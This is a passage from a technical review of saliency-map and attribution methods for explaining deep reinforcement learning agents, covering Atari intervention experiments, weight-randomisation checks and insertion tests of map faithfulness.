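N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k on frame x, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the fraction of that neuron's activation that LRP traces to object o. If two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3 on a frame, and LRP traces half of the first neuron's activation and a fifth of the second's to the ball, the ball's score on that frame is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.36.

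The 50 frames never change, so any change in an agent's profile must come from its weights. But in the actor-critic agents, the profile doesn't cleanly separate actions from predictions, because the actor and critic share the last hidden layer.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The two actor-critic algorithms were A2C, a close relative of A3C, and PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. The other two were DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

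The Breakout profiles of the different algorithms looked alike early in training but diverged later. At first, the shares of the ball and paddle rose and those of the bricks and score display fell, before the agents' scores improved much. To test whether the later difference affected play, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, where −1 means complete failure and 0 means no effect.

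| Algorithm | Approximate final score in Breakout | Approximate share of attribution on bricks | Relative change in reward with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 400 | 20% | about 0 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −1 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −1 |

Recolouring the score display and a wall changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The profiles had therefore revealed a weakness that was not visible in the game scores, where QR-DQN did about as well as A2C and PPO. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a few frames.

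The researchers suspected that the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN train on, was the cause. They retrained both with buffers ranging from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps. The brick share was about 25% with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This evidence is causal because the researchers deliberately changed the buffer size, but each result averages only three agents.

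In all four games, the final profiles of agents trained with the same algorithm resembled one another more than they resembled those of agents trained with other algorithms. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the results were between 0.80 and 0.93. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest that a test with 99 permutations can produce. The algorithms also had different settings, such as learning rates, so one can't attribute the separation to the learning rules alone.

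A second experiment used purpose-built versions of Pong, two of which had an extra ball. The extra ball earned nothing in one version, while in the other the A2C agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. Attribution was higher for the original ball in the first game and for the extra ball in the second. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball, and the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher attribution. Swapping the colours made no difference. The attribution therefore matched the agents' behaviour, but the training conditions could have produced both. The games also differed in more than reward, because the rewarded extra ball passed straight through the opponent's paddle while the unrewarded one bounced off it.

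In the third case, a PPO agent controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Proprioception, the information about the arm's own position and forces, received more attribution than vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had in effect memorised where the buttons were. They trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, and the buttons received a significantly larger share of attribution in these agents. With plain gradients instead of LRP, the difference had the same direction but the statistical test was inconclusive. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differed in skill as well as attribution. Moving the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones would have tested for memorisation more directly.

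The Atari results were more consistent across methods. Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Greydanus and colleagues' blurring. The large brick share for DQN and QR-DQN appeared with all three, although the percentages varied. SmoothGrad also raised the brick share for A2C and PPO.

An object's percentage of the saliency also depends on its size. Doubling the size of the ball in the custom Pong game increased its share even in an untrained network. Bricks cover a large area, so a 60% share doesn't mean that they matter more than the small ball. Comparing the same object across agents and training steps is safer, because its size stays constant. In custom Pong, the three alternative methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, whereas LRP put most of it on objects. The researchers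 took this as a reason to prefer LRP, but a map that highlights objects isn't necessarily accurate.

Someone also has to label the objects in advance, which makes distances and speeds hard to include. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) avoids labels by measuring how much of the frame has a normalised saliency above 0.1. With higher-resolution images, policy saliency became more concentrated in the Impoola network but stayed diffuse in the Impala network. This measure is easier to apply, but the saliency may be concentrated on something irrelevant.

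According to Beylier and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that the maps of PPO agents playing Atari games came to resemble human gaze more closely during training, and that this was associated with better play. Saulières suggests that such comparisons can help researchers understand an agent's failures. But an agent might play well using information that people ignore, so a resemblance to human gaze can't validate a map.

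### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

Applied studies often still rely on looking at maps. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a DQN to guide one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone five nautical miles in radius at its centre. At each step the agent could turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or keep its heading. The network's six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

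For every step of a sample episode, the researchers computed the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input and showed the results as bar charts. They divided the episode into phases:

- In the first 140 steps, the no-fly zone's coordinates had substantial saliency, and that of the distance to the target was increasing.
- Between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed near the zone, the saliency of the zone's coordinates peaked.
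- From step 200 to step 315, the distance to the target dominated and the zone's coordinates faded. The aircraft's horizontal position also became more salient.

Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted this as a shift in priorities from safety to reaching the goal, and wrote that the final maps "reflect the agent's confidence in its trajectory". They didn't test this interpretation. They compared the maps with the path of one successful flight, but didn't alter an input to see whether the agent would turn differently.

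There are also reasons to doubt it. The gradient of the highest Q-value measures how predicted return changes with each input, so the zone's coordinates could have high saliency without affecting which way the aircraft turns. The target is also fixed, so the distance to it depends entirely on the aircraft's position. The gradient with respect to distance treats the position as constant, which describes an impossible situation.

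The zone's coordinates present a more basic problem. The study describes a zone fixed at (20, 20), and an agent can learn to avoid a fixed obstacle from the aircraft's position alone. If the zone never moved during training, the network had no examples of how its estimates should change when the zone moves. The weights on a constant input only add a constant to each neuron, so the gradient for that input might peak for reasons unrelated to the zone. Training with zones in different places, and then moving one during a flight, would test the reading fairly.

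### Maps of robot controllers

Some robotics researchers do check a saliency map after computing it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, ranked the sensor readings used by a simulated four-legged robot. There were 64 numbers of nine types, including joint positions, joint torques and foot contacts. They used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Their baseline was zero, so a sensor that reads zero always gets a score of zero.

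Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocities together accounted for about 80% of the total importance. As with the aircraft, the ranking changed over time. The direction of gravity scored highest while the robot was righting itself after a fall, and joint positions scored highest once it was standing.

Yu and colleagues then trained new policies on subsets of the sensors. Policies with only the key readings achieved 94.7% of the full policies' performance at recovering balance, 99.1% at trotting and 93.7% at bounding. With only the five low-ranked types of reading, forward speed fell to 11.7% of the full policy's when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. But at balance recovery, one policy trained on the low-ranked readings did about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often.

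The key-sensor policies' results are good evidence that the selected sensors are enough to learn these gaits, but weaker evidence about what information the original policies used, because a new network may learn to use different information. The key-sensor policies may also have had an advantage because they began training from specially chosen poses, while the full policies began from random ones.

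In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulation, ran them on a small real driving robot, and compared their saliency maps by eye. The proposed agent's maps stayed on the lane markings and road edges in both settings, while a standard agent's maps drifted away from the lane in real images. On the real tracks without obstacles, the proposed agent travelled about nine times as far as the standard one. But its training used attribution maps from an earlier agent, both to decide which parts of the simulated images to distort and to regularise the new network. Its maps may therefore be partly a product of that training, so they can't serve as independent evidence of why it drives better. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible map doesn't guarantee successful control.

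*See like a Robot* (2026) applies a gradient map to a vision-language-action model, a much larger kind of controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but their maps raise the same question. This model also receives the three-dimensional position of each visible point. The gradients of its planned movement with respect to these positions were concentrated on the object it had to pick up, which suggested that it was using the object's location. The researchers then masked the positions of the object and the robot but left the colour image intact. Over eight pick-and-place tasks, the success rate fell from 52.9% to 42.1%. The model therefore uses some of the masked information, but the drop can't be attributed to the object alone because the mask also covered the robot. The model also kept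 about four-fifths of its original success rate, perhaps because the colour image still showed where the object was.

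## Testing those readings by changing the game

If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in Breakout, it should do so wherever the tunnel is. Atrey and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to test interpretations of saliency maps. They worked out what each interpretation implied about other game situations, then created those situations to see whether the implication held.

### What researchers had claimed

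They began by surveying 90 papers that cited work on gradient maps, blurring, object masking or attention. Eleven of these papers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the papers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also proposed an explanation, such as what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

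Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear the ships. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues thought that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They ran more games and found that it mostly died by running out of air.

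Many of the other claims would be difficult to check. One described a diver in Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. A narrower claim could be tested, for example that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies.

The survey covers only 11 papers, and 17 of its 46 claims come from one of them, Yang and colleagues (2018), so adding or removing a single paper could have changed the percentages. But the number of claims per paper doesn't affect the finding that only two of the 11 papers had tested any of their claims.

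### Intervening on the game state

Atrey and colleagues drew a causal diagram to show why a saliency map can't settle such claims. The game has a hidden state, which includes the position of every object. A drawing function, F, turns this state into pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action, and the action changes the game state. Observers use the word "behaviour" for many rounds of this loop.

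Blurring or masking part of a frame changes the pixels directly, without changing the game state. The result may be an image the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may have little relevance to normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state and let the game draw the new frame.

They distinguish three classes of intervention:

- A **distortion** changes the pixels but not the game state. Most saliency methods use distortions.
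- A **semantics-preserving** intervention changes the game state, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept that the claim is about. A mirrored Breakout wall still has a tunnel in it.
- A **fat-hand** intervention unintentionally changes something else that matters. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position.

The same change can fall into different classes depending on the claim. Mirroring only the wall preserves the tunnel's existence but not its distance from the paddle.

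To make a reading testable, they fit it into a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. Because a trained network's weights no longer change, Atrey and colleagues expect that if the network has learned R, the saliency on X will follow a similar pattern in every situation where the concept is present. They average this saliency over a box around the object.

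The template doesn't specify how similar two patterns have to be. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a network's faults needs clear criteria for success or failure and an intervention with predictable effects. Atrey and colleagues' claims include a prediction but no threshold for judging whether it held.

For the experiments they used *ToyBox* (2018), a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers alter the game state directly. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and on Amidar, in which the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. They chose their hypotheses by watching episodes and noting behaviour that was atypical, interesting or already much discussed, so the three case studies are not a random sample of the 46 claims.

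### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In their Breakout study, Atrey and colleagues started from a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. In one version they mirrored the wall of bricks from left to right. In another they mirrored the ball and paddle too, so the layout was the same except for its direction. In both versions, the saliency around the tunnel changed in pattern and intensity.

They also slid the wall sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The tunnel's distance from the paddle, which was on the right, might have explained this, but the original pattern did not reappear when they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They concluded that location was a confounder, because the tunnel's saliency as it formed depended heavily on where it formed.

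This is good evidence that the agent had no general tunnel detector. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because Atrey and colleagues measured saliency, not where the ball went. A direct test of B would continue the game from the altered state and count how often the agent hit the ball into the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues report a statistical test for Amidar but not for Breakout.

They also did not examine the agents that made the tunnel reading famous. Greydanus and colleagues had used recurrent agents, and part of their claim was about the timing of the saliency, which a mirrored wall does not test. Nikulin and colleagues had suggested, more modestly, that one of their own agents has no concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". If this account were applied to the A2C agent, the mirrored wall would count against it too, because a gap on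 the other side is also a place where bricks are missing. A habit tied to one part of the screen fits the results better.

### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent might associate a rising score with reward or use the score as a kind of lookup table. Amidar is deterministic, so a given score could reliably indicate how far through a memorised route the agent is. They combined these two explanations into the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board.

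They tested it by changing the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and reducing it by 1 to 20 at every step

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of the game. Each intervention changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early, and they single out the two that disordered the score (the resets and the random numbers) as degrading performance. Yet the saliency of the score display followed nearly the same course under all four as in the original game. They describe saliency as underdetermining behaviour, since an observer with only the saliency could not have told which agents were failing.

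They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object saliency, the coefficients ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the resets. A correlation of 0.274 means one quantity accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Blurring gave coefficients between −0.10 and −0.02, and gradient maps gave 0.26 to 0.29 for the three interventions with reported values.

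The paper's text describes the object-saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but its table lists three of the four as significant, with p-values below 0.001. The correlations are therefore better described as weak than as absent. The p-values are probably too small anyway, because they match what a standard test would give for 1,000 independent observations, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. The handling of early deaths may also have created some correlation. After a death, the researchers kept the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, so both diverge from their values in the original game at the same moment.

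The more useful result is that tampering with the score harmed the agent's play at all, which shows that the score pixels affect its actions, as the saliency maps had indicated. It is less clear what the agent uses them for. If it looked up its route by score, a frozen score should harm its play about as much as a random one, so the emphasis on the disordered scores is some evidence against the lookup table. Unfamiliar digits might also disrupt the network, since an agent would never have seen a score of 3,000 at the start of a game.

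A similar reading held up better in Sonic the Hedgehog. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports saliency maps that highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which change as the agent progresses through a level. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard is enough to memorise levels, and including it hurts generalisation. But as in the robot-sensor experiments, these agents were newly trained and were not the one in the original maps.

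### Moving the enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. The hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked whether the pattern was real by recording each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames of one episode. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther at each step and measured the saliency again.

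If closeness increases saliency, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative. These are the correlations for two of the saliency methods, with an asterisk where the reported p-value is below 0.05:

| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blurring, observed | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
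| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. With 1,000 frames, a correlation that large would have a tiny p-value, but the paper gives 0.35, which is what −0.0298 would produce.

Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation between saliency and distance. Their object-saliency data partly support this, since the two significant correlations have opposite signs. With blurring, however, all five observed correlations are significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicts. Gradient maps also give five negative correlations, four of them significant, though none is stronger than −0.145. People who thought the maps showed nearby enemies as brighter had noticed a real but weak tendency, at least for some methods.

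The interventions undermine the causal claim. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for object saliency fell to nearly zero. The same happened with blurring for enemies 3, 4 and 5, while enemy 2's correlation turned positive but was not significant. In ordinary play, distance varies along with other things, such as the player's location in the maze and how much of the maze remains to be covered, and one of these may have produced the observed pattern. Enemy 1 is an exception, with a weak but significant effect in the predicted direction. It was salient more often than the others, so the researchers had more data on it. The gradient results for moved enemies can't help, because the table gives zero for every slope, correlation and p-value. A correlation of zero can't have a p-value of zero, so the calculation appears to have failed.

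Moving an enemy also puts it in a different passage, perhaps at a moment when it would never be there. The intervention therefore changes more than distance, which makes it somewhat fat-handed by Atrey and colleagues' own definition. As in Breakout, they measured saliency and not the behaviour in the hypothesis. An agent could avoid enemies very well while being equally sensitive to near and distant ones.

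### Faithful maps and justified interpretations

A saliency map can be faithful even when the interpretation that accompanies it is unjustified. The map is faithful if it accurately shows what the network's output depends on in a given frame. The interpretation is justified if there is good evidence for what it adds to the map, such as a general concept, a purpose or a prediction about other situations.

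Suppose that a Breakout network's value estimate rises by 0.4 when there is a gap at the left of the wall, but doesn't respond to gaps elsewhere. A faithful map will be bright on a left-hand tunnel and dark on a right-hand one, so mirroring the wall will make the bright patch disappear, much as the pattern broke down in Atrey and colleagues' experiment. Both maps are correct, and the mistake was to describe sensitivity to one place on the screen as a concept of tunnels. The Amidar score is a similar case. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but the explanation of how the agent used it was doubtful.

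However, the tunnel experiment can't prove that the maps were faithful. An inaccurate saliency method might give different results for the two walls even if the network treated them alike. The conclusion that the agent lacks a general concept of tunnels therefore depends on the maps being reasonably accurate. If they aren't, the experiment discredits the method but doesn't show what the agent has learned.

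In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often fail to check two assumptions: that a method represents meaningful properties of the network, and that the chosen examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. A tunnel map could satisfy the first assumption and fail the second, because one tunnel in one place is a poor sample of tunnels. Leavitt and Morcos still want researchers to use intuition, and they think an interpretability method can supply a hypothesis for another method to test.

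*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found the same division in networks that estimate rewards instead of choosing actions. Saliency predicted how sensitive a learned reward function was to changes in the environment, but it did not show whether an agent trained on that function would still learn the right behaviour after the change, which someone reusing the function would need to know.

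### How far the conclusion reaches

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory. Maps can suggest hypotheses, but researchers need other evidence before accepting them. This conclusion follows from the causal diagram almost regardless of the case study results, because changing the pixels of one frame can't establish how an agent would behave in a different game state.

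Their broader claim, that maps can't be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour, rests on only three hypotheses, two games and one type of agent with default settings. The agents were feed-forward, so they carried no memory between decisions beyond the recent frames in their input. Atrey and colleagues expect parts of the method to work for recurrent agents, but not repeated interventions, because a recurrent agent can remember what happened before the change. For example, an enemy that jumps across the maze at every step would contradict the agent's memory as well as alter the current frame.

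The method also requires a game that researchers can modify, though they can sometimes do without one. Atrey and colleagues point out that researchers could make all the Breakout changes by editing the pixels, and that checking for a correlation may rule out a false hypothesis before anyone runs an experiment.

### Later experiments

Later researchers have mostly applied the approach to other agents and claims, so their work extends the Breakout and Amidar results but doesn't replicate them. Beylier and colleagues, for example, used recoloured bricks to check their attribution profiles. The clearest case of a misleading map comes from Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Importance maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible understanding of the game. But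 the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents use that paddle to judge the ball's height. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes the agents play worse.

Blüml and colleagues test this with a version of the game called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This change should not make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but it could not show that the agent was using the paddle instead of the ball.

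LazyEnemy is one of more than 224 altered versions of Atari games in the HackAtari collection. Blüml and colleagues ran several types of agent on about 30 of them, covering 17 games, and every type scored lower overall than on the originals. They designed most of the changes to make the games simpler, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, so that greater difficulty would not explain a drop. They also had 128 people play one of 15 games and then a variation of it, to check that people could adapt. These experiments measure what agents do, which the Amidar and Breakout studies often left out. But a drop in score alone doesn't identify the shortcut, since an agent may fail because the new screen is unfamiliar in some other way.

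Some readings have passed a demanding test. In *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers used attribution from a hidden layer to identify features that seemed to detect particular hazards in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. The interpretation was correct but incomplete. The original agent hit buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when they were made invisible, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

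The same study offers a possible reason for the Breakout result. The researchers found understandable features only in agents trained on many different levels. An agent trained on just 100 levels relied on irrelevant background objects and seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted. The researchers suspect that networks learn general concepts only when training is varied enough to require them, although they call this idea "highly unproven". Breakout begins with the same wall every time, so an agent may never need a concept of tunnels that works in more than one place.

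Changing a game has also become much easier. HackAtari overwrites the game's memory, so it can't alter anything not stored there, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules, objects and rewards in the source code. An agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to retrain agents as well as test them. PPO agents trained on the standard versions of 15 games generally did worse on altered ones. But the rewritten games are not exact copies, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that agents don't transfer directly between simulators. Claims about an agent trained on the original Atari games still need to be tested in those games.

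In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) took the opposite approach and reproduced the original console exactly. Their emulators match a reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 supported games, and gradients can pass through the whole machine. Researchers can therefore check an attribution against the known mechanism that connects, for example, the joystick to the screen. Maier and colleagues argue that explanations of deep networks still lack this kind of ground truth. Their emulators provide it for the console, but not for the network that plays the game.

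## Testing the maps against known causes

Huber and colleagues point out that experiments like Atrey and colleagues' can't show whether observers have misread a map or the map itself is wrong. Checking the map on its own requires independent knowledge of what the network's output depends on, and the most direct way to get that knowledge is to plant the cause oneself.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose an agent that plays well for a bad reason. For each frame, they found the action to which a strong trained agent, the expert, assigned the highest probability. They then added a pattern of pixels at the top of the screen, with one position per action and only the expert's choice lit.

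New networks learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames. The "overfit" agents could do this by using the hint and ignoring the game. The control agents had the same training, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to rely on the game. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above human level. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

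In all three games, the overfit agents' saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels and clearly differed from the control agents' maps. This is evidence for the blurring method, because the researchers knew beforehand where the useful information was. But they judged the maps by eye and gave no figure for how much saliency fell on the hints. In some frames, the overfit agents' maps also highlighted the ball, as the researchers mention when discussing a survey of students who watched these agents. This could be an error in the map, or the network may have used the ball a little. Scrambling the hints for a trained agent and measuring the drop in its score would have shown how much it relied on them, but the paper describes no such test.

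The hints were also easy for this method to find. If a hint is a single bright pixel on a dark background, a Gaussian blur three pixels wide cuts its brightness to about 2%, which removes almost all of the hint's information. A cause spread across the screen would be much harder to find.

A larger limitation is that these agents learned by supervised imitation. They were trained to output the expert's action for each frame, and the hint was a copy of that action. The networks never had to learn from reward which features matter for what happens later, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps are accurate for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also tests only maps of the policy, since there was no return to predict.

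Repeating the test with reinforcement learning is difficult. Researchers have planted artificial features in image data sets and scored saliency methods on finding them, but Huber and colleagues note that an agent has no ready-made data set to alter, and that nobody knows how an artificial feature should affect its long-term decisions. One could draw hints on the screen during training, but would then have to confirm that the agent had learned to follow them before using it to judge a map.

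### Randomising the network

Another check destroys what the network has learned and looks at whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to DQN agents as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for the trained agent on a given frame.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
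3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each of these maps is to the original.

They measured similarity in three ways, by comparing the ranking of the pixels, local patterns of brightness, and edges. They also compared each map with the original after reversing its sign, and kept the higher similarity, so that a map that had only swapped light and dark would still count as similar. For reference, pairs of completely random maps had average similarities between about 0.01 and 0.04.

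If a saliency map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't reflect what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines the ball whatever the weights are. A method can pass this check and still produce nonsense, as long as the nonsense depends on the weights. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that don't work at all, not to rank the rest.

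They ran the randomisation test on 1,000 states from each of four games. Most of the methods passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. LIME's maps kept similar edges after randomisation, but this is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels regardless of the network. The boundaries therefore stay the same while the scores inside them change.

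The more serious problem was that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a preference for one action over another. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, but this made little difference. They then changed the formula to measure only the chosen action's output, instead of adding up the changes in every output, and the maps depended far more on the learned weights. They concluded that the original formula picks up a general disturbance across the outputs instead of anything specific to the action.

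The formula for the saliency score suggests why the map looks similar when the output weights are random. If blurring a region changes the activity of the last hidden layer by Δh, and W is the matrix of output weights, the score is ½‖WΔh‖². When the weights in W are independent random numbers with an average of zero and equal variance, the expected score is proportional to ‖Δh‖². A region that changes the hidden layer four times as much as another will, on average, score 16 times as high, even though the outputs are meaningless. The trained network's map tends to be bright in the same places. With a single output and a signed score, random weights can give the same region a positive or negative score, so the maps no longer look alike.

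This fault is consistent with the success of the hint-pixel experiment, because an overfit network has to carry the hint as far as its last hidden layer. Huber and colleagues tested only Q-networks, but the formula for A3C logits has the same form, so maps of an actor may share the problem. The critic has only one output, so its formula does not sum over outputs.

### A dispute about gradient maps

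Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a popular kind of gradient map, failed the randomisation check on image classifiers. The method works like an ordinary gradient map but sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. They argued that it partly reconstructs the image, much as an edge detector does.

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) dispute that this applies to agents. They trained Q-learning and A3C agents, with and without memory layers, on Breakout and Seaquest. They judged six kinds of map by eye, calling a highlight stable if it appeared in most frames of a video. Plain gradients produced noisy maps, and guided backpropagation produced the most stable ones.

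These clear pictures can't settle the dispute, because Atari games show sharp objects on plain backgrounds, and an edge detector would also highlight the ball and the fish in nearly every frame. The study lists no experiment on a network with randomised weights. However, for a Seaquest agent that stayed at one depth, the maps had strong gradients around fish at that depth and hardly any around fish elsewhere. This counts against a pure edge detector, since all the fish have outlines.

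The study's best evidence comes from two programming errors. An agent with a value branch and an advantage branch was already scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, so the errors weren't obvious from its score. In the maps, however, the gradients from the value branch were strong but chaotic. This led Rosynski and colleagues to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake where the branches merged. Anyone can confirm such errors in the code, so the maps had helped find a real cause. This shows that the maps are useful for debugging, but not that any given highlight is accurate.

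Rosynski and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, which explains a chosen output using a convolutional layer's feature maps, the grids of numbers that show where the layer has detected each pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. Because Grad-CAM starts from one action's output, they expected it to highlight the fish that the agent was about to flee or shoot, but they found no visible connection between the map and the action. It also failed to highlight Seaquest's oxygen bar. Guided backpropagation did highlight the bar. The network's value estimate was sensitive to running out of oxygen, but the agent had never learned to surface for air.

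### Restoring pixels in order of importance

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the pixels a saliency map marks as brightest affect the network's output most. A deletion test removes pixels from the frame, from most to least salient, and runs the network after each step. If the map is right, the chosen action's output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts with a fully hidden frame and restores the pixels in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

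Suppose someone restores a frame in four equal steps. With one map, the chosen action's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.70 after the first step and to 0.80 after the second, where it stays. With another, it starts at 0.25 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 after the four steps. The areas under the curves are 0.71 and 0.39, so the first map scores higher. Both curves must end at 0.80 because the last step restores the original frame.

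Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They restored each frame's 7,056 pixels 84 at a time. They compared five methods (Occlusion Sensitivity, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring, SARFA, RISE and LIME) and a baseline of random maps. The agents were DQNs trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders.

They measured two outputs separately. One was the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the original frame, which mostly reflects how good the situation is. The other was an estimate of the action's advantage, its Q-value minus the average over all actions, which reflects the preference for that action. These are the average scores with black as the hidden colour:

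| Game | Output measured | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | LIME (best of three versions) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
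| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

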